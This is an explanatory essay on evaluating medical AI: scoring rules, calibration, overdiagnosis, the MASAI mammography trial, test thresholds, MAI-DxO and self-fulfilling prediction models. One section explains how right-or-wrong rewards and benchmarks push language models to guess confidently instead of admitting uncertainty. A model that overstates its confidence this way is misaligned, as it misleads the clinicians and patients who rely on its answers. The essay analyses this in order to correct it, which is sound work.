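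A good enough Brier score does limit the extra loss from wrong decisions. A forecast leads to the wrong decision only if the threshold lies between the stated risk and the true risk. The extra loss is then the distance from the true risk to the threshold, which is at most the error in the forecast. The average extra loss at any one threshold therefore can't exceed the square root of the excess Brier loss. If the excess Brier loss is 0.0001, for example, the average extra loss is at most 0.01, on the scale where a false alarm has a loss equal to the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, that is no more than 20 needless treatments per 1,000 patients. But at a threshold of 1% it could be as many as 1,000, so this limit is almost useless for decisions where a missed case is far worse than a false alarm.

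People who know roughly which thresholds matter can leave the others out of the score. Flores and colleagues derived a simple way to do this. They raise forecasts below the chosen range to its lower end and lower those above it to its upper end. They then calculate the Brier score, subtract the part that even perfect forecasts would incur, and divide by the width of the range. With a range of 1% to 20%, Model L's 60% becomes 20%, and so do the true risks of 40% and 80%. This removes all of Model L's excess loss and none of Model H's.

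This answers a well-known criticism by Assel and colleagues that the Brier score averages over thresholds no clinician would consider. However, few machine learning researchers use proper scoring rules to evaluate classifiers. Flores and colleagues surveyed conference papers and found that fewer than 15% of the relevant ones did.

### When the share of sick patients changes

Prevalence also affects how useful a probability is. Developers often train medical models on data with a higher share of sick patients than doctors see in practice. Suppose half the patients in the training data had a clot, and the model gives a new patient an 80% chance of having one, or odds of 4 to 1. In an emergency department where only 6% of such patients have a clot, correcting for prevalence means multiplying those odds by 6/94, which lowers the probability to about 20%.

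In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue that a measure for medical AI should allow for changes in prevalence, reflect how serious false positives and false negatives are, and reward calibration. Accuracy weights both errors equally, discards the model's predicted probabilities, and depends on the prevalence in the test data.

The area under the ROC curve ignores calibration. Flores and colleagues show that, for a calibrated model, it corresponds to accuracy averaged over many possible prevalences. But the model's own scores determine how much each prevalence counts, so when we test two models on the same patients, we are in effect averaging their accuracy over different imaginary populations.

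The log score is also an average over prevalences, with weights that don't depend on the model, but it covers a range far too wide for any clinic. The paper's solution is to fix the cost ratio, ask experts for the lowest and highest plausible prevalence, and average the net benefit between those limits. The weight is spread evenly on a log-odds scale, so if the limits are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, about half of it falls on each side of 1 in 1,000. The result is an adjusted log score that moves forecasts outside the relevant range to its nearer end and has the same units as net benefit.

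As a demonstration, Flores and colleagues examined predictions of death in hospital for intensive care patients in the public part of the eICU database. The area under the ROC curve was noticeably higher for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, which suggests that the predictions were better for them. But when they compared the two groups at the same death rate, accuracy was consistently lower for African American patients. The predictions were better at separating African American patients who died from those who survived, but they were badly miscalibrated for this group and almost perfectly calibrated for Caucasian patients.

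The adjusted score measures both effects in the same units, so one can see which is larger. The finding about race is much less certain. Flores and colleagues say the sample is too small to generalise from, because African American patients made up only about a tenth of the data and about a tenth of patients died. To use the method, someone also has to supply the cost ratio. The researchers found that letting the ratio vary along with prevalence led to formulas too unwieldy to be practical.

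### How language models meet scoring rules

Language models are first trained with a proper scoring rule. In this stage, called pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next in a text. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the one that came next. This is the log score, extended to many possible outcomes.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is why models at this stage are often well calibrated. If raising or lowering all the probabilities above some level would reduce the loss, training would normally have made that adjustment already. The paper reproduces OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after later training.

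However, pretraining rewards honest probabilities about text, not about patients. Doctors tend to publish case reports about unusual diseases, so a report of chest pain may be much more likely to end with a rare diagnosis than a real patient with chest pain is to have one. Calibration also doesn't prevent false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that if, for example, a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect a model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

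Developers then often use reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the reference label and 0 for anything else. Since "I don't know" also earns 0, guessing never lowers a model's reward. Kalai and colleagues found the same incentive in the benchmarks developers use to compare models. Of ten popular benchmarks, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave partial credit. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) adds that this kind of training can lead a model to put most of its probability on a single output. That is a drawback in medicine because a doctor usually wants to know what else the problem could be.

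### Adding a Brier term to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a language model to give a confidence, q, along with each answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and reporting its true confidence in it.

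Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. Replacing the Brier term with the log score doesn't work, because the log score's penalty has no upper limit. If a model had a 50% chance of being right, its expected reward would be 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 for an honest attempt, but 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. An honest attempt would earn more only if the model had at least about a 65% chance of being right.

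Damani and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of those paragraphs so the model would often have good reason to be unsure. To measure calibration, they grouped the answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and the share of its answers that were right.

| | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
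|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with a Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the trained task, the Brier term almost eliminated the calibration error and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Prompting the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to reason about its uncertainty lowered the error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Calibration also improved on six other sets of questions, but the average error was still 0.21, large enough that an answer given to a doctor as "80% confident" might be right only 60% of the time.

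Later work has also found that calibration doesn't always carry over to new tasks. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) trained a similar model on trivia and search questions with only a Brier reward. Its calibration error fell from 42% to 16% on those questions but stayed at about 33% on school mathematics problems. *RL-ARC* (2026) tries to improve calibration by also using the confidence a model expresses while still reasoning. None of these experiments involved patients, and a hospital's patients may differ from a model's training cases at least as much as the mathematics problems differed from the trivia questions.

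### Penalties for wrong answers

A simpler approach is to let the model decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state a confidence target, t, in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For a model with a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

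The expected score from answering is positive only if p, the probability that the answer is correct, is above the target t. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a target of 50% and 9 points at 90%. Net benefit gives false positives this same weight relative to true positives.

Stating the target allows a single model, in principle, to do best at every target. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often declines to answer will score best under some penalties, and one that rarely declines will score best under others. Kalai and colleagues say that penalties would ideally reflect real harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users.

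Telling a model about the penalty is not enough to make it act accordingly. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty and found that the models' stated confidence hardly changed, which is correct, because a penalty doesn't affect how likely an answer is to be true. But the models failed to abstain when their own confidence implied that they should. The models tested included OpenAI's GPT-5 series, which newer models have since overtaken.

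An early attempt to train one model to follow any target also failed. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to how a common training algorithm scales rewards. The algorithm generates several answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the spread of rewards in the group. The division removes the information that distinguishes one target from another. If half the answers in a group are wrong and the other half are abstentions, each wrong answer gets −1 and each abstention gets +1, whether the penalty for a wrong answer was 1 point or 9.

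He and colleagues left out the division and gradually scaled down the rewards at high targets to keep very large penalties from making training unstable. When they raised the target from 10% to 90%, a small version of the resulting model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. A larger version came much closer to its targets on most tests, but it fell short by an average of 37 percentage points on a set of obscure factual questions.

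They also prove that the reward used by Damani and colleagues is twice the average score over all confidence targets t from 0 to 1, where a correct answer scores 1 − t, a wrong answer scores −t and an abstention scores 0. This is Schervish's result with answering in place of treating. Training with a Brier term therefore gives every target equal weight, including many that a particular user would never choose.

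A stated confidence is more useful to a doctor than an abstention, but it has to be precise enough. When He and colleagues trained a model with the Brier term, all its confidences were multiples of 0.1, although the instructions didn't require this. If such a model answered "no clot" for the woman with chest pain, it could put her chance of a clot at 0% or 10%, but not at 6%.

A confidence target also can't replace a treatment threshold, because it doesn't account for the harm a wrong answer would do. The answer "no clot" has a 94% chance of being right, so a model with a 90% target should give it. But if a missed clot is 20 times as bad as a needless anticoagulant, the doctor should still treat the patient.

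## Overdiagnosis and the value of further tests

Treatment doesn't always help patients whose disease doctors find early, although the calculations so far have assumed that it does. Cancer is the main example. A small tumour can meet every pathologist's definition of cancer and still grow so slowly that the patient dies of something else without ever having a symptom. Finding more of these tumours makes an AI more accurate but leaves its patients worse off.

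### Correct diagnoses that do harm

False positives and misdiagnoses both reduce accuracy. A mammogram is a false positive if it looks suspicious but the biopsy then finds nothing wrong. A misdiagnosis is a wrong final diagnosis, such as when a pathologist mistakes a benign growth for cancer.

An overdiagnosis counts as an accurate diagnosis because the woman does have cancer, even though it would never have harmed her. It often leads to overtreatment, or treatment that does more harm than good. But doctors can avoid overtreatment by monitoring a tumour instead of removing it, and they can also overtreat a dangerous disease.

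Some writers use "overdiagnosis" more loosely. *Preventing overdiagnosis* gives a narrow definition, close to the one here, and a broad one that includes lowering the threshold for calling someone ill. Carter, Degeling and colleagues argue for defining overdiagnosis at the population level, as happening when the profession accepts a diagnosis as correct but the label or resulting treatment does a population more harm than good. Under this definition, overdiagnosis depends partly on values, since people can disagree about how bad an unnecessary operation is.

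Even on the narrow definition, overdiagnosis depends on the patient's life expectancy as well as the tumour. A cancer that would take 15 years to cause symptoms is a threat to most people of 50 but not to most people of 85.

### How a population reveals overdiagnosis

Doctors can almost never tell which patients they have overdiagnosed. If a surgeon removes a small tumour and the patient is well 20 years later, either the operation saved her or she never needed it. Her case looks the same either way, though she will probably believe the operation saved her.

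Across a whole population, deaths from a cancer should fall if screening finds dangerous cases in time to cure them. If screening mostly finds harmless cases, diagnoses rise and deaths stay about the same.

This happened in South Korea after the government began a national screening programme for several common cancers in 1999. The programme didn't cover the thyroid, a gland in the neck, but many clinics offered an ultrasound scan of it as an extra for $30 to $50. *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"* (Ahn, Kim and Welch, 2014) reported that the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses in 2011 was 15 times the rate in 1993, while the death rate stayed stable. Nearly all the patients had surgery, and most then needed hormone tablets for life. Insurance claims for more than 15,000 of them showed that 11% had damage to the glands that control calcium in the blood and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord.

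A real epidemic could have produced the same figures only if treatment had improved just fast enough to cancel out a fifteenfold rise in cases, which is hard to believe. In 2014 a group of Korean doctors publicly called for an end to routine thyroid scans, and within about a year the number of thyroid operations had fallen by roughly a third, which is also hard to explain if the epidemic was real.

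Survival rates would have given the opposite impression. Suppose 100 people a year are diagnosed with a cancer and 20 of them die of it, so 80% survive. If screening also finds harmless tumours in 300 other people, the survival rate rises to 95%, although the same 20 people die.

### What an AI learns from pathologists' labels

Adamson and Welch (2019), in *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem*, warned that AI could make overdiagnosis worse. The reference labels for a cancer-detecting AI are pathologists' verdicts of "cancer" or "not cancer". They object that pathology has no gold standard for cancer (Cancerworld, *Artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis*). A pathologist judges what cells look like now, and some cells that fit the definition would never have caused symptoms or death. The AI therefore learns what looks like cancer to a pathologist. The labels don't record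 whether the cancer will shorten or worsen patients' lives, which is what patients need to know.

By itself, this shows only that an AI that copied pathologists' verdicts perfectly would overdiagnose at the same rate per slide as they do. An AI would make overdiagnosis worse only if it increased the number of slides or detected fainter abnormalities.

Adamson and Welch expect the first of these. Healthcare IT News reports their argument that algorithms will be faster and cheaper than people, so doctors will examine more tissue from more patients. This is a prediction about how doctors and hospitals will behave, but the cheap thyroid scans in South Korea had this effect without any AI. The second seems likely too, since developers advertise their systems' ability to find what a radiologist would miss.

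Adamson and Welch also propose a partial remedy: using the disagreements between pathologists. They point out in a newspaper article that these disagreements are informative, because patients with an early cancer have more reason for optimism if some pathologists doubted that it was cancer. Developers normally want a single label for each image and treat disagreement as noise, but an AI could learn to put disputed cases in a category between "cancer" and "not cancer". Doctors might then offer monitoring instead of surgery.

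This would help with tumours whose appearance is ambiguous, but not with tumours that never grow even though every pathologist calls them cancer. Many of those in South Korea must have been of this second kind.

### Ten extra cancers

An invented example shows how a test can become more accurate without benefiting patients more. Suppose 10,000 women have a mammogram, and 100 of them have a tumour that a pathologist would call cancer. Radiologists working alone find 60 of the tumours and raise 200 false alarms. With an AI, they find 70 and raise the same number of false alarms. Sensitivity rises from 60% to 70% and accuracy from 97.6% to 97.7%. Net benefit also rises at every treatment threshold, because there are more true positives and no more false ones, so the AI is an improvement by every measure described so far.

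Now suppose that, of the 10 extra cancers, three are dangerous and seven are harmless. All ten women have treatment. Three of them gain an early cure and seven go through surgery, and perhaps radiotherapy, for nothing. If an early cure is worth v needless treatments, the total gain is

3v − 7

which is positive only if v is greater than 7/3, or about 2.3. At v = 5 the women gain the equivalent of avoiding eight needless treatments. At v = 2 they lose the equivalent of one.

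Many people would put v well above 2.3 if the alternative to an early cure is death. But the calculation assumes that all three women with dangerous tumours needed the early diagnosis. If two of them would have done just as well if treated after symptoms appeared, only one woman gains, and v must be greater than 7.

A second AI might flag the three dangerous tumours but not the seven harmless ones. It would be less accurate than the first, with a sensitivity of 63%, but better for patients whatever the value of v, as long as an early cure is worth anything. So the earlier result, that an AI with a higher ROC curve can do better at every cost ratio, holds only if the labels mark disease worth treating.

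### What the MASAI trial found

The best evidence on how AI affects cancer screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish mammography trial. When its final results appeared in January 2026, no other randomised trial of AI-supported mammography had reported any, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, which is standard practice. In the other group, a commercial AI first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, as AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains. The AI also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists.

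*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) used interval cancers as its main outcome. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They are a better measure than the number of cancers found at screening, because a woman usually learns of an interval cancer from a symptom, so few are harmless. An earlier paper from the trial, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström and colleagues, 2025), described the cancers found at screening.

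| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Invasive | 270 | 217 |
| In situ | 68 (20%) | 45 (17%) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* reports that radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with almost the same number of false positives, and had 44% fewer readings to do. This is an excellent result for both accuracy and workload.

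The effect on interval cancers is less clear. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference, 82 cases against 93, could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse than standard screening, and it did. AusDoc also reports 21% fewer large tumours among the interval cancers, and 27% fewer cancers of subtypes other than luminal A, the least aggressive. We would expect this pattern if the AI helps to catch dangerous cancers early, but these comparisons involve even fewer cases.

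The trial's evidence on overdiagnosis comes from adding the cancers found at screening to the interval cancers, which gives 420 with AI and 355 without. Women were assigned to the two groups at random, so both groups should have started with about the same number of tumours. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared later, so 65 more women were diagnosed with cancer.

Some of these 65 women must have had tumours that would eventually have caused trouble, though not within two years. The rest were overdiagnosed, but the trial doesn't show how many were in each group. If all 65 had been overdiagnosed, AI-supported screening would have produced about six needless diagnoses for each interval cancer it prevented. If none had been, it would have given 65 women an earlier start on treatment they were going to need anyway.

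Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread beyond the milk ducts or lobules where they began. Many in situ cancers never spread, so they are an obvious candidate for overdiagnosis. But 12 of the 23 were high-grade, the kind most likely to become invasive, and there was no increase in the lowest grade. The other 53 extra cancers were invasive. Most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, which fits both early detection and overdiagnosis, but 21 were of the more aggressive subtypes. These figures suggest that the AI is not just finding the mildest tumours, though a tumour's grade describes how it looks and does not show whether it would have harmed the patient.

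Following the women for longer would help distinguish overdiagnosis from earlier detection. If the AI only found cancers sooner, the control group should catch up over the following years and the gap of 65 should close. Any gap that remained would be overdiagnosis. But this works only while the control group continues without AI. Once everyone has AI-supported screening, it will find harmless tumours in the control group too, and the gap will close even if some of the extra cancers were overdiagnosed. And if the control group never got AI, the comparison would still measure only the overdiagnosis that AI adds to that from ordinary mammography. A difference in deaths would be more convincing, but detecting one would take many more women and many more years.

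### Training on what happened later

If the labels are the problem, developers could train an AI on whether a tumour later spread or killed the patient, rather than on whether a pathologist called it cancer. Such an AI might learn to recognise harmless tumours better than any pathologist can, and so reduce overdiagnosis. It could also learn from features that no pathologist has thought to check.

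This is the best reply to Adamson and Welch, and their argument doesn't rule it out. But the data are hard to get, because doctors treat most of the cancers they find. Suppose surgeons remove 100 tumours, 30 of which would have been fatal, and the operation cures 25 of those 30. The other five patients die, so the training data for an AI that learns from deaths would show 95 tumours with a good outcome, including 25 that would have been fatal without surgery. If doctors trusted the AI and stopped operating on tumours like those 25, patients would die.

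The AI needs to learn from untreated tumours. Doctors now monitor many low-risk prostate and thyroid cancers instead of removing them, which provides some examples. These patients aren't typical, though, because doctors choose monitoring for tumours that already look mild. A trial that randomly assigned patients to surgery or monitoring would avoid that bias, but it is ethical only where doctors are unsure which is better.

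Old mammograms are another source. When a woman has an interval cancer, developers can check her previous mammogram for early signs of a tumour they now know was growing fast. An AI trained to give such cases more weight would at least favour tumours that matter. It would still lack examples of tumours that would have stayed harmless for 20 years, which developers can get only by waiting. Kaul and Khurshid found that few developers of medical AI train on patients' outcomes.

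### When a test is worth doing

Overdiagnosis is one drawback of looking harder for disease. Tests can also hurt patients directly, take up time and lead to more tests, so doctors have to decide when one is worth ordering.

A test can improve treatment only if some result would change what the doctor does, and whether one would depends on how likely the disease already is. Suppose instead that the emergency department's scanner is working, with the lower sensitivity and specificity given earlier, 96% and 89%. A missed clot is again 20 times as bad as a needless anticoagulant, so the treatment threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%.

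The scan is useful for the woman with a 6% chance of a clot. A positive result would raise the probability to 36%, so she should have the drug. A negative result would lower it to 0.3%, so she shouldn't.

The same scan would be pointless for a patient with a 60% chance of a clot. Even a negative result would leave a 6.3% chance, which is above the treatment threshold, so the doctor should give the drug whatever the scan shows. The scan would also be pointless for a patient with a 0.5% chance, because a positive result would raise it only to 4.2%, which is below the threshold. The doctor should still withhold the drug, though few would dare to after a positive scan.

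Pauker and Kassirer turned this reasoning into two thresholds in their 1980 paper. Let B be the benefit of treating a sick patient and H the harm of treating a healthy one, as before. Let Se and Sp be the test's sensitivity and specificity, and R the harm that the test itself does. If we compare testing with doing nothing, a test gains Se × B for a patient with the disease, loses (1 − Sp) × H for a patient without it, and costs R in either case. It is better than doing nothing when the probability of disease is above the testing threshold:

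((1 − Sp) × H + R) / ((1 − Sp) × H + Se × B)

Testing is better than treating straight away when the probability is below the test–treatment threshold:

(Sp × H − R) / (Sp × H + (1 − Se) × B)

Below the first threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Between the two thresholds, the doctor should test and act on the result. Above the second, the doctor should treat without testing.

A CT scan for a clot involves radiation and an injected dye that can cause an allergic reaction. Suppose the scan's harm, R, is a tenth of the harm of a needless anticoagulant. With H = 1 and B = 20, the thresholds are 1.1% and 47%, and the woman's 6% chance of a clot is well inside that range. Her expected loss is 0.25 with the scan, 0.94 if the doctor treats her without it, and 1.2 if the doctor does nothing.

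The formulas also reveal what a rule of thumb assumes. Doctors usually stop looking for a clot below about 1.8%, and with these figures that limit is right if the scan is about a quarter as bad as a needless anticoagulant. If it were more than about 0.8 times as bad, the two thresholds would cross, and no patient should have it. (Some doctors test below the threshold to protect themselves against lawsuits, which is a cost to the doctor that R leaves out.)

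Overdiagnosis raises the testing threshold, because finding a harmless case does not benefit the patient. For example, Wiener, Schwartz and Woloshin reported in *Time Trends in Pulmonary Embolism in the United States* (2011) that diagnoses of blood clots in the lung rose by 81% in the eight years after CT scans for clots came into use, while the death rate fell by only 3%. Many of the extra clots were presumably small and would have dissolved unnoticed.

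Suppose that 30% of the clots a scan finds are harmless. Treating a harmless clot is as bad as treating a patient with no clot, so the average benefit of treating a clot falls from 20 to 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 1 = 13.7. The testing threshold therefore rises from 1.1% to 1.6%, even though the scan detects the same clots as before and is just as accurate.

### An AI that orders its own tests

Until recently, most diagnostic AI did not need testing thresholds because it received the test results with the rest of the case. Newer systems choose the tests themselves. The best known is Microsoft's MAI-DxO, the subject of a study published in *Science* in October 2026.

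Microsoft researchers built a benchmark called SDBench, described in an early version of their study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025). They converted 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. A doctor or an AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file answers, revealing a finding only if asked for it. If a test result isn't in the file, the model invents one that fits the case.

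A second language model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and 4 or more counts as correct. It gives a 4 if the diagnosis is incomplete but the patient's care would stay largely the same. So unlike most benchmarks, the grading partly reflects what a doctor would do with the answer, but it counts all wrong answers the same.

MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one language model play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and the second picks tests that would distinguish between them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks the others' work. Together they decide whether to ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis.

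DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes a patient in the study who kept falling, bruised easily and was losing teeth. GPT-5 on its own ordered a series of tests for nerve disorders and never found the cause. MAI-DxO linked the symptoms to the patient's stomach surgery and lack of fruit in their diet, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

The final study added 325 emergency department cases that were more typical. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the accuracy on both sets.

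| | Journal cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83% | 80% |
| Doctors with reference materials | 36% | 47% |

Without reference materials, doctors got 22% of the journal cases right. They were generalists working alone, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist, so the comparison is weak evidence of how MAI-DxO would do against a hospital team. Still, the gap is very large, and it is also wide on the emergency cases, which are closer to a generalist's normal work.

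SDBench also adds up the price of each consultation. In the early version, a visit costs $300, and test prices come from a large American health system's 2023 price list. DoNews reports the average costs for the journal cases in the final study.

| | Accuracy | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| MAI-DxO with GPT-5 | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |
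| Doctors with reference materials | about 36% | $4,725 |

The version with a budget cost less than half as much as the doctors and was more than twice as accurate. This is good evidence that an AI can be more accurate while ordering fewer or cheaper tests. But a simulated panel doesn't always save money. *CDPR* (2026), which trained a small model to weigh cost when choosing examinations, found that systems in which several language models deliberate tend to order extra tests to confirm a suspected diagnosis. MAI-DxO may avoid this because one of its five simulated doctors is assigned to object.

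The table also shows how much the last few correct diagnoses cost. Without the budget, MAI-DxO spent $3,189 more per case and diagnosed 2.3 percentage points more cases correctly, or about $139,000 for each extra correct diagnosis. That is cheap for a diagnosis that leads to a cure but a waste when there is no treatment, and SDBench counts both the same.

### Does SDBench charge for harm?

SDBench accounts for a test's harm only through its price. Nori and colleagues say they use price as a stand-in for several burdens, including how invasive a test is and how long the result takes, but price tracks these burdens only loosely. An MRI scan usually costs more than a CT scan but involves no ionising radiation, so a system that minimises cost will tend to choose the CT. SDBench also penalises a biopsy that causes a serious bleed in one patient in a hundred no more than an equally priced scan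 that harms nobody. In effect, it replaces R, the risk of the test in Pauker and Kassirer's formula, with the test's price. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that a system for real patients would have to consider risk and discomfort as well as cost.

SDBench does not penalize tests for turning up findings better left alone. A real body scan often shows a small lump unrelated to the symptoms. The doctor then has to decide whether to investigate it, and the patient may end up with a biopsy or an operation for something harmless. In SDBench the consultation ends with the diagnosis, so the only penalty for an unneeded scan is its price. The simulated results also have to fit the case, which leaves little room for unrelated findings.

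The choice of cases matters too. Nori and colleagues note that they could not measure false positives because none of the journal patients was healthy or had a harmless condition. When every patient has something remarkable, it makes sense to keep looking. Tuning a system on such cases would not teach it when to tell a patient that nothing needs doing, which is often the right answer in a family doctor's surgery.

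SDBench's rewards also differ in a subtler way from what a patient needs. Nori and colleagues praise tests that most reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis per dollar. Under Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds, uncertainty matters only if it affects treatment. If a patient has one of two untreatable nerve diseases, a test that tells them apart can correct the diagnosis but may do nothing for the patient's health, although some patients would want to know. If a patient almost certainly has a harmless virus but might have meningitis, a test for meningitis is worth doing even though it will hardly ever change the diagnosis.

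Microsoft plans to try MAI-DxO on real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. According to EconoTimes, the researchers will compare its assessments with those that doctors make independently. The trial will include ordinary patients, some of whom need no treatment, so it could show how often MAI-DxO raises a false alarm. To learn whether its tests do more good than harm, the researchers would also have to let its advice affect some patients' care and follow those patients' outcomes.

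## Predicting an outcome versus choosing a treatment

An AI trained on patients' outcomes instead of pathologists' labels still learns from people doctors were treating. It predicts what will happen to a patient if doctors keep treating similar patients as they did before. But a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know what would happen to the patient both with and without it.

### Risk under past care

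*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, a 1990s project that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. One program produced readable rules, and according to one of them, asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

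The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and that care worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher.

An accurate prediction can then lead to a terrible decision. Suppose, using invented figures, that intensive care cuts these patients' risk of death from 30% to 5%, and 95% of them receive it. Their death rate is then 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 30% = 6.25%, well below the 10.9% for all 14,199 patients in one of the project's datasets. A model that puts their risk at 6.25% is perfectly calibrated. But a doctor who sends such a patient home because of that figure raises the patient's risk to 30%.

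The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, they had an area under the ROC curve of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients. They could correct its weight for asthma by hand, but they couldn't check what else a neural network had learned. When Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on the old data, it also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason.

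Correcting a model by hand works only for patterns that look wrong to a doctor. If intensive care had merely brought the asthma patients' death rate down to the average, probably nobody would have noticed.

Including treatment among the model's inputs doesn't solve the problem either. *The risks of risk assessment* (Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of PREDICT, a New Zealand model that estimates five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure tablets, the estimate is 11%. If the user changes the entry to "no tablets", it falls to 8%. This is probably because doctors prescribed the tablets to people with a history of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out. Training only on people who don't take tablets would also give about 8%, because those people were healthier to begin with.

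Ignoring treatment has its own drawback. British doctors use a model called QRISK3 to help decide who should take statins, but its developers ignored statins that patients started during the study. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that a person may therefore appear to be at low risk because similar people later took the drug.

### How a harmful prediction can come true

Acting on a prediction can also make it more accurate. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for patients likely to live longest. It trains a model on its records to predict survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they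 no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it was helping most.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 500 patients have slow-growing tumours and 500 have fast-growing ones. With slow-growing tumours, 60% survive for six months whether or not they have radiotherapy. With fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with it and 20% without it. The model was trained when everyone had radiotherapy, so it predicts 60% survival for the first group and 40% for the second. The hospital now gives radiotherapy only to patients whose predicted survival is above 50%.

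| | Before the hospital uses the model | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within six months | 500 | 600 |
| Accuracy with a cut-off of 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.22 |

All three scores improve even though a hundred more patients die. Treating only the fast-growing tumours would have halved radiotherapy without any extra deaths.

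Calibration does get worse, because the model still predicts 40% survival for a group in which only 20% now survive. But if the developers retrain it on the new records, it will predict 20% and be calibrated again. The case for withholding treatment will then look even stronger.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this can happen in a simple setting. The model divides patients into two groups. The hospital used to treat either everyone or no one and now treats only one group, while the mix of patients stays the same. If the hospital treats the group with the better prognosis, and treatment harms neither group, the area under the ROC curve cannot fall. But patients are worse off if the hospital used to treat everyone and the treatment was helping the group that no longer gets it. Both results hold regardless of how accurate the model was on the old records.

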